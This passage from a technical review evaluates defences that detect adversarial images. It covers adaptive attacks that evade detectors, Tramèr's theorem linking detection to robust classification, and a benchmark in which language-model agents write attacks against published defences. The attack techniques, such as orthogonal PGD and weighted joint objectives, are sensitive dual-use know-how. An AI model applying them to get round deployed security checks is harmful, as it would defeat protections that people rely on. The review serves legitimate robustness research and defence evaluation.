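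The same check casts doubt on some detector benchmarks. In Aldahdooh and colleagues' tests, attacks made on a substitute network evaded LID far more often than attacks made on the real classifier, which suggests that the direct attack was a poor test of the detector. HALO passes this check, because attacks made for it did more damage than transferred ones.

### Passing every check is not proof

Carlini and colleagues warn that some useless defences would pass every check on their list, and that some of the strongest known defences don't pass them all. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object to a growing habit of treating the five signs as a conclusive test. They studied defences that add random noise inside the network, and found that the signs miss some cases of masked gradients.

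The invented example with changes A, B and C shows one way this can happen. With λ set to 0.1, the search settles on C. Doubling the steps makes no difference because the search has already found the lowest total. A gradient-free search that minimised the same total would also end at C, because the fault is in the quantity being minimised, not in the gradients. Tramèr and colleagues call such a quantity inconsistent, because a better value doesn't always mean a stronger attack, and they found this fault in many published tests. Of the checks in the table, only the last one, which records the two scores separately, would reveal it.

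They also found that researchers often reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers. In complex defences, often only one or two parts mattered, and an attack aimed at those was easier to run and debug. Against many detectors, it was effective to match the altered image's internal features to those of a real image from another class, which removes the difference that a feature-based detector depends on.

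According to Tramèr and colleagues, the tools for a proper test already existed but were not being used carefully enough. Careful testing takes time and a willingness to prove one's own work wrong. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones. They noted that Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking them. A detector may therefore have a good published record only because nobody has tried hard to break it.

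### Standard attacks

One response is to give every evaluator the same strong attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- two versions of PGD that choose their own step size and maximise different losses
- FAB, which looks for a small change that crosses a decision boundary
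- Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four attacks. The variety helps because some attacks fail badly on some classifiers, and because attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images. If two attacks each fool a classifier on 40% of images but share only half of their successes, together they fool it on 60%. Fixed settings also prevent defenders from choosing weak ones, accidentally or deliberately.

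AutoAttack is still widely used. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a study of privacy in trained models, uses it to measure robustness and describes it as a response to the 2019 checklist. But AutoAttack was built for plain classifiers, and Bryniarski and colleagues note that automated attacks of this kind are difficult to apply to detectors. Running AutoAttack on the classifier and then checking how many images the detector catches is a non-adaptive test, however strong the four attacks are.

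Even on plain classifiers, other attacks can be stronger than AutoAttack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its best known accuracy, which is the figure from the strongest evaluation so far. The paper also uses a program to choose the combination of attacks. A ranking of detectors could use the same two columns, so that its maintainers can update a detector's result when someone finds a stronger attack.

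An attack's strength also depends on its software implementation. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that many tests rely on unverified code, mismatched models and unequal amounts of computing. Their tool, AttackBench, runs different implementations of gradient attacks under the same conditions and ranks them by how close they come to the best result. A report that a detector "withstood PGD" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the attack's settings and code.

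### Can AI agents do the testing?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one has to suit its defence. That is true of a fixed program like AutoAttack, but an AI agent can read a defence's code, write an attack, run it and revise it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models do this.

They began with 612,495 papers, almost all of those posted to a large preprint server over ten years, and narrowed them to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code would not run after a few hours of work, often because it depended on outdated software. They ended up with 51 implementations from 46 papers. They also added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, which are published defences rewritten to be easy to analyse.

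The agent gets the defence's code, a working way to run it, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It has to return altered versions of those images within the budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for handwritten digits. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the clean ones. Scoring needs no human judgement, because anyone can run the returned images through the defence and count the errors.

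| Attacker | Published | Real code broken | Course exercises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | July 2025 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | July 2025 | 37% | 87% |

The July results are from the conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025). The best score on real code rose from 21% to 37% in four months. Agents have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so these figures probably understate current agents' abilities. Even a perfect attacker would not reach 100%, because some defences on the list are partly robust. For example, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier was still 47% accurate in Athalye and colleagues' tests.

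The March version also shows where the agents got stuck. Carlini, Rando and colleagues divided the work into four steps, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got this far on the 51 real implementations:

| Step | Completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence as a function from image to class probabilities | 31 |
| Make it possible to compute gradients | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a many-step attack | 11 |

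In twenty of the failures, the agent could not get the code into a usable form, so it never got as far as testing robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, because the agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. Failures at later stages often happened because the agent did not recognise masked gradients. In one case, the agent made up a gradient that added up the pixel values.

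Several of the defences are detectors, and the agents' results against them varied. Five of the six agent set-ups reduced MagNet's accuracy from 71% to below 1%. All six reduced the accuracy of BAARD, a 2023 detector that passes each image through three successive tests, to below 1% or close to it. Only two set-ups have a recorded result against the Honeypot system, and both left its accuracy unchanged at 37.7%. Bryniarski and colleagues had evaded that detector every time, so the agents' failure is not evidence that the detector is robust. Its starting accuracy was also well below the 87% in the earlier re-test, which suggests that the benchmark's copy was not working as its designers intended. Carlini and colleagues caution that they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings, and that a success in the benchmark is not a definitive break.

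Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models might have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt this mattered much at the time, because giving an agent the relevant attack paper barely improved its results. Stronger models may make better use of such papers, so future versions of the benchmark will need new defences.

### What automated testing would change for detectors

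A benchmark could include an attacking agent that produces new images for each detector and each threshold, instead of using a fixed set. In the March tests, an attempt cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At those prices, engineers could repeat the attack whenever they retrained the classifier or changed the threshold, while few can afford to have human experts do so.

The scoring would have to change, because a single accuracy figure does not separate accepted errors from forced rejections. SR@5 would measure the errors, and a separate test could measure the rejections. Designers would also have to release code that runs, since an agent can't evaluate a detector that it can't start.

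A break by an agent would be as conclusive as a break by a person, because anyone can check the images. A failure would mean much less until agents become very reliable. Suppose 90% of new detectors are breakable and an agent breaks 40% of those. After a failed attempt, the chance that the detector is breakable is

0.90 × 0.60 / (0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10) = 0.84

so the failure has hardly changed the picture. If the agent broke 95% of breakable detectors, the chance would drop to 31%, and surviving the test would be real evidence. Benchmark designers can estimate an agent's reliability by including detectors that people have already broken, as long as the agent hasn't seen the solutions. They can also examine how it failed. The authors of *AutoAdvExBench* have put the logs of their agents' attempts online in *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, where a reader can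 tell an attack that ran properly and failed from one that never ran.

Designers could also tune their detectors against the standard agent. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can overfit to the attack used in its training, and that testing with the same attack then overestimates its robustness. An agent that writes a new attack each time is harder to overfit to than a fixed program, but if the agent always tries the same few ideas, a detector could pass by blocking only those.

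## Is detecting an adversarial image easier than classifying it correctly?

Detecting an adversarial image and classifying it correctly are closer in difficulty than they seem, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong, while a classifier has to find the right label. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector that withstands every change up to a distance ε could be used to build a classifier that withstands every change up to ε/2, although that classifier would be far too slow to run.

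Tramèr illustrates this with two invented claims about CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier that supposedly stays 90% accurate under L∞ changes of up to 4/255. Defence B can also reject images, and supposedly reaches 90% at 8/255. Researchers would doubt the claim about A, because the best comparable classifier at the time reached about 79%. The claim about B sounds more believable, but the theorem implies that the two claims are equally strong.

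### Counting failures with and without rejection

Tramèr calls the worst-case failure rate of a plain classifier f its robust risk:

robust risk = E[ max over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of 1{ f(x′) ≠ y } ]

Here y is the true label of x, d is the distance measure, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Now let g be a classifier with a detector, which returns either a label or ⊥, meaning "rejected". Its robust risk with detection is

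E[ max over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of 1{ g(x) ≠ y or g(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ]

Robust accuracy with detection is one minus this number. An image counts as a success only if g labels the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version. Rejecting a clean image counts as a failure, so a system that rejects everything scores zero. Rejecting an altered image does not count as a failure, however small the change.

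### Turning a detector into a classifier

The new classifier h takes a possibly altered image x̂ and works as follows:

1. Run g on x̂. If g returns a label, return that label.
2. If g rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g accepts, and return its label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

This works because an attacker limited to changes of size ε/2 cannot move the original image out of the search area. The search may find a different accepted image first, but that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. If g is robust at ε, it correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance of the original.

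The proof shows that whenever h fails, g fails too. Suppose h gives a wrong label to some x̂ within ε/2 of a clean image x. There are three ways this can happen:

- g accepted x̂ and gave it the wrong label. Since x̂ is within ε of x, g is not robust on x.
- g rejected x̂, and the search found an accepted image x′ with the wrong label. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε, so again g is not robust on x.
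- g rejected everything within ε/2 of x̂, so h guessed. That region includes x itself, so g rejected a clean image, which counts as a failure.

The robust risk of h at ε/2 is therefore no higher than g's robust risk with detection at ε. Clean accuracy is no lower either, because h copies every label that g gives to a clean image.

The search makes h impractical, because there are far too many images within ε/2 to check. An engineer could search with PGD instead, but PGD can miss an accepted image, and then the guarantee no longer holds. The construction needs no new training data, however, because it uses the finished detector as it is.

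Error-correcting codes work in the same way. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 00000 and 1 as 11111. The receiver can detect an error if noise flips up to four digits, because it takes five flips to turn one codeword into the other. Picking the nearest codeword corrects the error only if noise flips at most two digits. If the sender transmits 00000, two flips can produce 00011, which is still closer to 00000, but three can produce 00111, which is closer to 11111. In Tramèr's construction, clean images correspond to codewords, and the attacker's change corresponds to noise.

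### Turning a classifier into a detector

The converse of the theorem also holds, so a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector searches all images within ε/2 of its input and rejects the input if the classifier labels any of them differently from the input.

To see why, suppose an attacker moves x by ε and the detector accepts the result with a wrong label. The classifier must then give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of the altered image, including the point halfway back to x. But that midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where a robust classifier gives the right label, so this cannot happen. (L2 and L∞ distances always allow such a midpoint.)

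Rejection can therefore double the perturbation budget that a system withstands. On CIFAR-10, the type of classifier Tramèr used as a yardstick had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255 and 65% at 8/255. With unlimited computing power, the converse would turn the classifier that is robust at 4/255 into a detector with about 79% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255, about 14 percentage points above the classifier's accuracy at that budget.

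The detector loses clean accuracy because it also rejects clean images that lie close to a boundary between classes. Its clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. The top-ranked classifier on RobustBench labels 93.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and at most 73.7% under attack at 8/255. A detector built from it for a budget of 16/255 would reject at least 21% of the clean images that the classifier gets right.

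Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable in a two-class problem. Whatever rule decides when to abstain, greater robustness comes at the expense of performance on ordinary inputs. Tramèr's theorem leads to a similar conclusion, because limits on the accuracy of robust classifiers carry over to detectors. If no classifier can combine a given clean accuracy with a given robust accuracy at ε, no detector can combine them at 2ε. (Tramèr's text gives the detector's budget as ε/2, but 2ε is what follows from the theorem.)

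### Checking published claims

Few detector papers report robust accuracy with detection, but many report a false positive rate and a miss rate. Tramèr converts these with a simple bound:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (classification error + miss rate + false positive rate)

The bound is pessimistic because it can count the same image more than once. For example, a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had a classification error of 5% on CIFAR-10, a miss rate of at most 19% and a false positive rate of at most 20%, under adaptive attacks with an L2 budget of 4. That gives

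1 − (5% + 19% + 20%) = 56%

If this is right, there is a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%. On handwritten digits, the same detector's test allowed changes of up to 8.9, more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget could often replace one digit with another, so the good result must come from a weak attack.

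The table compares some of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined with the best classifiers of the time. Most of these detectors appeared in earlier sections. The detector by Roth and colleagues adds noise to an image and checks how the logits change.

| Detector | Dataset | Budget ε | Claimed accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | Digits | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
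| KD+BU | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Mahalanobis (Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Miller and colleagues' result, for instance, implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.45, while the best classifier then known had 30%. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any then known. Tramèr describes these classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, which is fair for nine of the twelve. The other three, including the one implied by KD+BU, were ahead by at most seven percentage points.

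Most of these papers tested only fixed attacks. Their miss rates are averages over those attacks, but the conversion treats them as worst-case rates. The check therefore mostly shows how much a paper would be claiming if its detector worked equally well against every attack within the budget. None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification.

Passing the check is not evidence that a detector works. Roth and colleagues' detector passes, yet it was one of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated in 2020.

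### Do today's records change the verdicts?

Robust classifiers have improved since then. On RobustBench, the classifier that Tramèr used for comparison has a robust accuracy of about 65% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. A very wide network by Bartoldson and colleagues reaches 73.71%, and it still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026).

Two other models score higher under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists MeanSparse, a modified version of the leader, as the most robust, at 75.28%. But a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks it second. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The best result has therefore risen by about nine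 or ten percentage points.

That is not enough to change most of the verdicts we can check with these figures. A classifier's robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so the best accuracy at a small budget is also an upper limit for the same classifiers at a larger one. The Mahalanobis detector's results imply 81% at 10/255, and those of a detector by Li and colleagues 80% at 13/255, both above today's best at only 8/255. The results of a detector by Yin and colleagues imply 90% at an L2 budget of 0.85, while Wu and colleagues reach 86.06% at 0.5.

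NIC implies a classifier that is 96% accurate under attack at 2/255. The leader and the vision transformer are only 93.7% and 95.8% accurate on clean images, so neither could match this, though a classifier trained for such a small budget might do better. Records at an L2 budget of 0.5 don't show whether classifiers have caught up with Miller and colleagues' detector. To do so, the best accuracy at 1.45 must have risen from 30% to 75%. The accuracy implied by KD+BU was only seven points above the best classifier's, so classifiers may well have matched it since. That wouldn't make KD+BU a reliable detector, because attackers who knew about it had already evaded it.

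Robust classifiers are also less accurate on clean images, which helps to explain why detectors remain attractive. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. In the CIFAR-10 group with an L∞ budget of 8/255, robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. A detector leaves the classifier unchanged, but its false alarms can discard correct answers. Raghuram and colleagues' detector rejected up to 20% of clean images, so it could lose more correct answers than adversarial training does.

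### Detectors with a proof

Certified defences have a mathematically proven robust accuracy, so weak attacks cannot inflate their results. Systems that abstain whenever their certifier finds no proof, such as those Lorenz and colleagues attacked, are a practical version of the converse. They reject more images than necessary because the certifier sometimes cannot prove that a stable label is stable.

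Other certified detectors have a built-in "abstain" class, and prove that every permitted change leads either to the right label or to that class. Tramèr compared one of these, by Sheikholeslami and colleagues, with a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10:

| Detector's L∞ budget | Certified accuracy with detection | Certified classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
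| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The detector does almost exactly as well as the classifier does at half the perturbation budget. This suggests that, in practice, the option to reject inputs lets a model withstand changes about twice as large, although two pairs of numbers are weak evidence. The theorem does not guarantee this match, because it allows unlimited computation. With unlimited computation, anyone could certify an ordinary robust classifier by checking every permitted change to an image.

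Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) later replaced the single abstain class with several in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*. Adding more classes did not work well on its own, so they changed the training to make the network use all of them. They report a better trade-off between clean and certified accuracy than earlier methods.

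### Can extra computing buy robustness?

The theorem does not prove any detector's claims wrong. Tiny changes to a photograph do not fool people, so robust classification is presumably possible, and a detector that implies a very robust classifier could be a breakthrough. Tramèr thinks such a detector's claims are more likely to be wrong, partly because many of these detectors use simple statistical tests.

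This judgement assumes that a slow robust classifier is about as hard to build as a fast one. Tramèr gives two reasons to think so. In a simplified problem that Schmidt and colleagues analysed, greater robustness requires more data, regardless of how much computing is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already produce a classifier that labels every training image correctly under attack, so the difficulty seems to lie in generalising to new images.

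Progress since then has weakened the second reason. The current leader was trained on 300 million synthetic images, compared with one million for the earlier yardstick, and RobustBench lists both as using no extra real data. Wu and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 71.3% to 75.0% by using a larger network and training it for five times as long. More computation during training has therefore improved robustness somewhat, whereas Tramèr's construction uses more computation on each new image. The rankings can't show whether this helps, because RobustBench excludes classifiers that run an optimisation loop on each input.

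In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) compared detecting an attack with mitigating it, which means giving a correct output despite the attack. They proved that for classification, detection is possible exactly when mitigation is. For tasks with many correct outputs, such as generating text, they constructed a case where mitigation is possible but detection is not, so detection can be the harder task.

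The October 2026 revision of that paper, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), adds that a defence can be strictly stronger than every fixed model published in advance if it keeps computing after it receives the input. Both results depend on cryptographic assumptions, and the task behind the first was built for the proof. They show that extra computing can matter in principle, but provide little evidence about whether it would help with photographs.

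### Threats the theorem does not cover

The proof only works if the size of two changes made together is never more than the sum of their separate sizes. Stickers and patches can break this rule if the size of a change is measured as the number of pixels in the smallest square that covers it. A 5 by 5 patch in one corner of a CIFAR-10 image has size 25, and so does a second patch in the opposite corner. But the smallest square that covers both is the whole image, which has 1,024 pixels, far more than the sum of 50. The proof therefore doesn't cover patches measured this way, and detecting them could be much easier than classifying patched images correctly, or just as hard.

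The theorem also covers only images whose correct label is one of the classifier's classes. For example, if a classifier has no dog class, the existence of a monitor that rejects dog images does not imply that a classifier could identify them as dogs.

Rejection can also help much more when an attack has no distance limit. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) considers an attacker who can move an image's internal features any distance, but only in a few randomly chosen directions. Classifiers that must always answer are provably vulnerable to this attacker, but one that abstains when no training example is close enough can be provably robust. Tramèr's result doesn't apply here because it depends on halving the attacker's distance limit, and this attacker has none.

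### Later work on the value of rejection

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* argues against letting defences reject altered images without penalty. One of its examples is CCAT, which trains a classifier to have low confidence on attacked images and rejects low-confidence answers. On handwritten digits with an L∞ budget of 0.4, CCAT had 75.5% robust accuracy with detection and rejected only 1.8% of clean images. But for 99.3% of the test digits, an attacker could force a rejection with a nearly invisible change of at most 0.02.

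The paper generalises the converse to allow for this cost. Suppose rejection counts as an error for changes of up to αε, and is free beyond that. A detector that rejects everything within δε of a class boundary then has a robust error no higher than the classifier's at a budget of

max{ (α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε }

With α = 0 and δ = 1/2, this budget is ε/2, as in Tramèr's converse. The best δ is (1 − α)/2, which gives a budget of (1 + α)ε/2. If rejection counts as an error for perturbations up to ε/4 (α = 1/4), the underlying classifier must be robust at 0.625ε instead of 0.5ε. If rejection always counts as an error (α = 1), it gives no advantage. The proof is for two classes, and *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* shows that on some data no detector can do better.

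In practice, PGD can replace the impossible search for a nearby image that has a different label. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, had already suggested a baseline that abstains near the boundary of an adversarially trained classifier. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, combined this idea with transduction, in which the defender retrains the classifier on the incoming unlabeled images before classifying them. Their system reached 73.9% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 against an attack designed to defeat it.

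Most of the gain came from rejection. Accuracy fell to 51.6% without rejection, but only to 72.5% when the incoming images were left out. The benefit for an ordinary fixed classifier is less clear, because Palumbo and colleagues report 63.4% in one test of an adversarially trained classifier with rejection and 45.8% in another.

They also apply Tramèr's check to their own result and note that 73.9% is below the "theoretical upper bound" of 79%. The 79% is only the accuracy of the best classifier Tramèr had for comparison at 4/255, so a better classifier would raise it. The theorem also assumes a fixed detector, while their detector changes with each batch of images. Their result is plausible by this standard, but the check can't confirm it.

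## Do any detectors hold up against attacks aimed at them?

None of the six recent detectors described below has a convincing record against attackers who know about it. In the two most credible tests, more than half of the attacks succeeded at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Some of the other results look much better, but the attacks used show signs of being weak, and one detector's designers ran no adaptive attack. All the adaptive-attack results come from the detectors' own designers, whereas the researchers who broke the detectors in earlier sections were mostly outsiders.

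### Training a detector on attacks against itself

In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) train the detector on attacked images and leave the classifier unchanged. Their method, RADAR, starts with an ordinary image network that labels images as clean or attacked. They repeatedly attack the classifier and the current detector together, and train the detector on the resulting images. They use orthogonal PGD, the version of Bryniarski and colleagues' attack that picks steps toward fooling either the classifier or the detector that have little effect on fooling the other.

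They trained six detectors on each of three datasets, with an L∞ budget of 16/255. These are the average AUROCs:

| Dataset | PGD, before RADAR | Orthogonal PGD, before | PGD, after RADAR | Orthogonal PGD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| House numbers | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet (50 classes) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Before the extra training, the detectors detected ordinary PGD attacks perfectly but were useless against the adaptive attack. Afterwards, they seemed to resist both. At a false positive rate of 5%, no more than 6% of adaptive attacks both fooled the classifier and evaded the detector.

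Two results suggest that these attacks were too weak. First, their success rate generally rose as the budget shrank. Orthogonal PGD succeeded at most 5% of the time at 16/255, but up to 17% of the time at smaller budgets. Since a larger budget allows all the same changes, the best possible attack at 16/255 must succeed at least 17% of the time. Second, ordinary PGD, which ignores the detector, sometimes did better than the attack designed to evade it. For example, one ImageNet detector had an AUROC of 0.95 against ordinary PGD and 1.00 against orthogonal PGD.

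Lapid and colleagues observed that the attacker's loss stopped improving after a few steps and took this as a sign of robustness, but the loss would also stop improving if the attacker's search got stuck. Their step size of 0.03 was almost half the perturbation budget, so the search was coarse.

If the results were right, they would also imply a breakthrough in classification. One of the CIFAR-10 systems has a classification error of 6%, a false positive rate of 5% and a miss rate that rounds to zero. By Tramèr's bound, its robust accuracy with detection is at least 89% at 16/255, which implies a classifier that is 89% accurate under attack at 8/255, compared with about 75% for the best results in the previous section. RADAR may still be harder to evade than an ordinary detector, but testing it only on the training attack and a similar one can't show how much harder.

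A more modest result is easier to believe. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, pair the classifier with a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of it. They search for training images that make the classifier return a chosen wrong label, make the verifier lose the right one, and produce internal values like those of genuine images of the wrong class. The verifier learns to give these images their original labels. In use, the alarm score is

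A(x) = 1 − (verifier's probability for the classifier's label)

If the classifier predicts "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.02, the score is 0.98. Each class has its own threshold, and about 5% of clean images score above it.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked every detector in their comparison using that detector's own score, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. The last column covers only images that the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label.

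| Detector | AUROC | Attacked images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.03 | 99% |
| Energy | 0.02 | 99% |
| Mahalanobis distance (simplified) | 0.01 | 100% |
| Simple classifier of internal values | 0.03 | 98% |
| Verifier | 0.79 | 57% |

The older scores gave almost no protection and ranked nearly all attacked images as more familiar than clean ones. The verifier did much better but still accepted 57% of attacked images on both CIFAR-10 and house numbers, and 51% on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. At a stricter false positive rate of 1%, it caught only 22% of attacks on CIFAR-10.

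Nearly all of the benefit came from training on attacks. In one comparison, removing that training lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.01. The paper's most distinctive idea, making the internal representations of training images resemble those of genuine ones, slightly weakened detection. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed this step, the verifier accepted 51% of attacks on CIFAR-10 instead of 57%, but it was also less accurate on clean images.

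The L∞ test looks reasonably strong. The main attack took 80 steps, and three gradient attacks, two of them not used in training, gave results within half a percentage point of each other on CIFAR-10. However, each attack had to produce a wrong label chosen in advance. An attacker who accepts any wrong label has more options, so 57% is best read as a minimum.

The protection doesn't reliably extend to other kinds of change. With an L2 budget of 3.0, the verifier accepted 96% of attacked images on CIFAR-10, 95% on house numbers and 38% on STL-10. An L∞ limit of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, which is less than the 3.0 budget, but up to 5.2 on a full-size STL-10 image (96 by 96 pixels). If the test used full-size images, the L2 attack was comparatively weak on STL-10, which might explain the better result.

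### Looking for sudden jumps between layers

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, start from the observation that cropping, flipping or adding noise to an image affects a network's internal values fairly evenly from layer to layer, while the effect of an attack often jumps at one or two layers. A jump exceeded the normal range in 88% of attacked images, compared with 4% of harmlessly altered ones.

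A detector in use has no clean version for comparison, so Yun and colleagues rely on two indirect scores. For the recovery score, small networks trained on clean images try to rebuild the values z of each middle layer k from those of the last layer L:

eₖ(x) = ‖zₖ(x) − Rₖ(z_L(x))‖²

The score is high when these errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. For the output score, the detector slightly transforms the image and compares the change in the prediction with the change in the internal features. It then converts both scores to a scale on which clean images follow a standard bell curve, and adds the squares:

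RLT(x) = a² + b²

Squaring scores of 3 and 1 and adding the results gives 10. Squaring removes the sign, so an unusually low score also counts as suspicious, and an attacker can't simply push both scores down as far as possible.

The AUROC on CIFAR-10 was between 0.96 and 1.00 against attacks on the classifier alone. Adaptive attacks were far more damaging. The next table covers images that the classifier originally got right. It gives the share that, after the attack, the classifier got wrong and the detector accepted.

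| Attack | L∞ budget | Success at 5% false positives | Success at 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal PGD | 0.01 | 25% | 0.4% |
| Orthogonal PGD | 8/255 | 66% | 19% |
| PGD on a weighted sum of both objectives | 8/255 | 77–79% | 25–31% |
| SimBA (gradient-free, 1,000 queries) | 8/255 | 2% | 2% |

PGD on the weighted sum is the simplest way to attack the classifier and the detector together, and it worked better than orthogonal PGD. SimBA's low success rate is less informative. The attack used only the classifier's outputs and was not aimed at the detector, so it is a poor check for masked gradients there.

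Yun and colleagues tried weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 on the detector's score, and the weighted attack improved with each increase, so a weight above 1 might make it stronger still. They acknowledge that the detector performs poorly at low false positive rates and that stronger attacks have yet to be tried.

The detector does make attacks harder. For 99.8% of the images checked, the gradient for fooling the classifier pointed partly against the gradient for lowering the recovery score, so an attacker's two aims conflict. At a false positive rate of 50%, at most 31% of the attacks succeeded, whereas rejecting half of all images at random could let up to 50% succeed.

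When Yun and colleagues used an adversarially trained classifier instead, only about 7% of the weighted attacks succeeded at a false positive rate of 5%. This result is partly due to the classifier, and it excludes images that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. Still, the combination is worth testing by outside researchers with a wider range of weights.

### New networks and vision-language models

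A detector that uses a classifier's internal features can stop working when engineers replace the classifier. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reuses most of the old detector and trains only an adapter for the new network. Under joint attacks on the classifier and detector at 8/255, the adapted detector had an average AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.84 for a detector trained from scratch and 0.30 for the old one without a trained adapter. With only 1% of the training data, training from scratch worked better than adapting the old detector.

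The results for individual attacks follow an odd pattern:

| Attack | Steps | AUROC of the adapted detector |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.84 |
| PGD | 20 | 0.87 |
| Carlini-Wagner style | 40 | 0.89 |
| Adaptive-step PGD | 100 | 0.91 |

The attacks also differ in other ways, but a longer search should normally do more damage, and here it did less. Perturbation waste could explain this. The attacks add the two objectives with equal, fixed weights, and the classifier's loss can grow without limit, so extra steps may raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong label without helping to evade the detector. If so, 0.88 is too high. *GraphRectify* also reports no detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, which makes it hard to judge how the detector would perform in use.

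*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, by the same two researchers, describes a detector that compares an image with 70 general descriptions of things such as animals, vehicles and food. It summarises the matches and their stability in 43 numbers. When the detector was trained and tested on the same attack, its AUROC was 0.91 to 1.00. Under attacks designed to account for the detector, its AUROC was 0.77 to 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.81 to 0.86 on STL-10.

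The paper does not specify the adaptive attack's objective or settings, but another of its results suggests the attack was weak. In the same test, a Mahalanobis detector still had an AUROC of 0.74 against PGD on CIFAR-10. In *Learning to Verify*, a direct attack reduced the AUROC of a simplified version of that detector to 0.01. The tests used different networks, so some difference is expected, but one this large is hard to explain if both attacks were strong.

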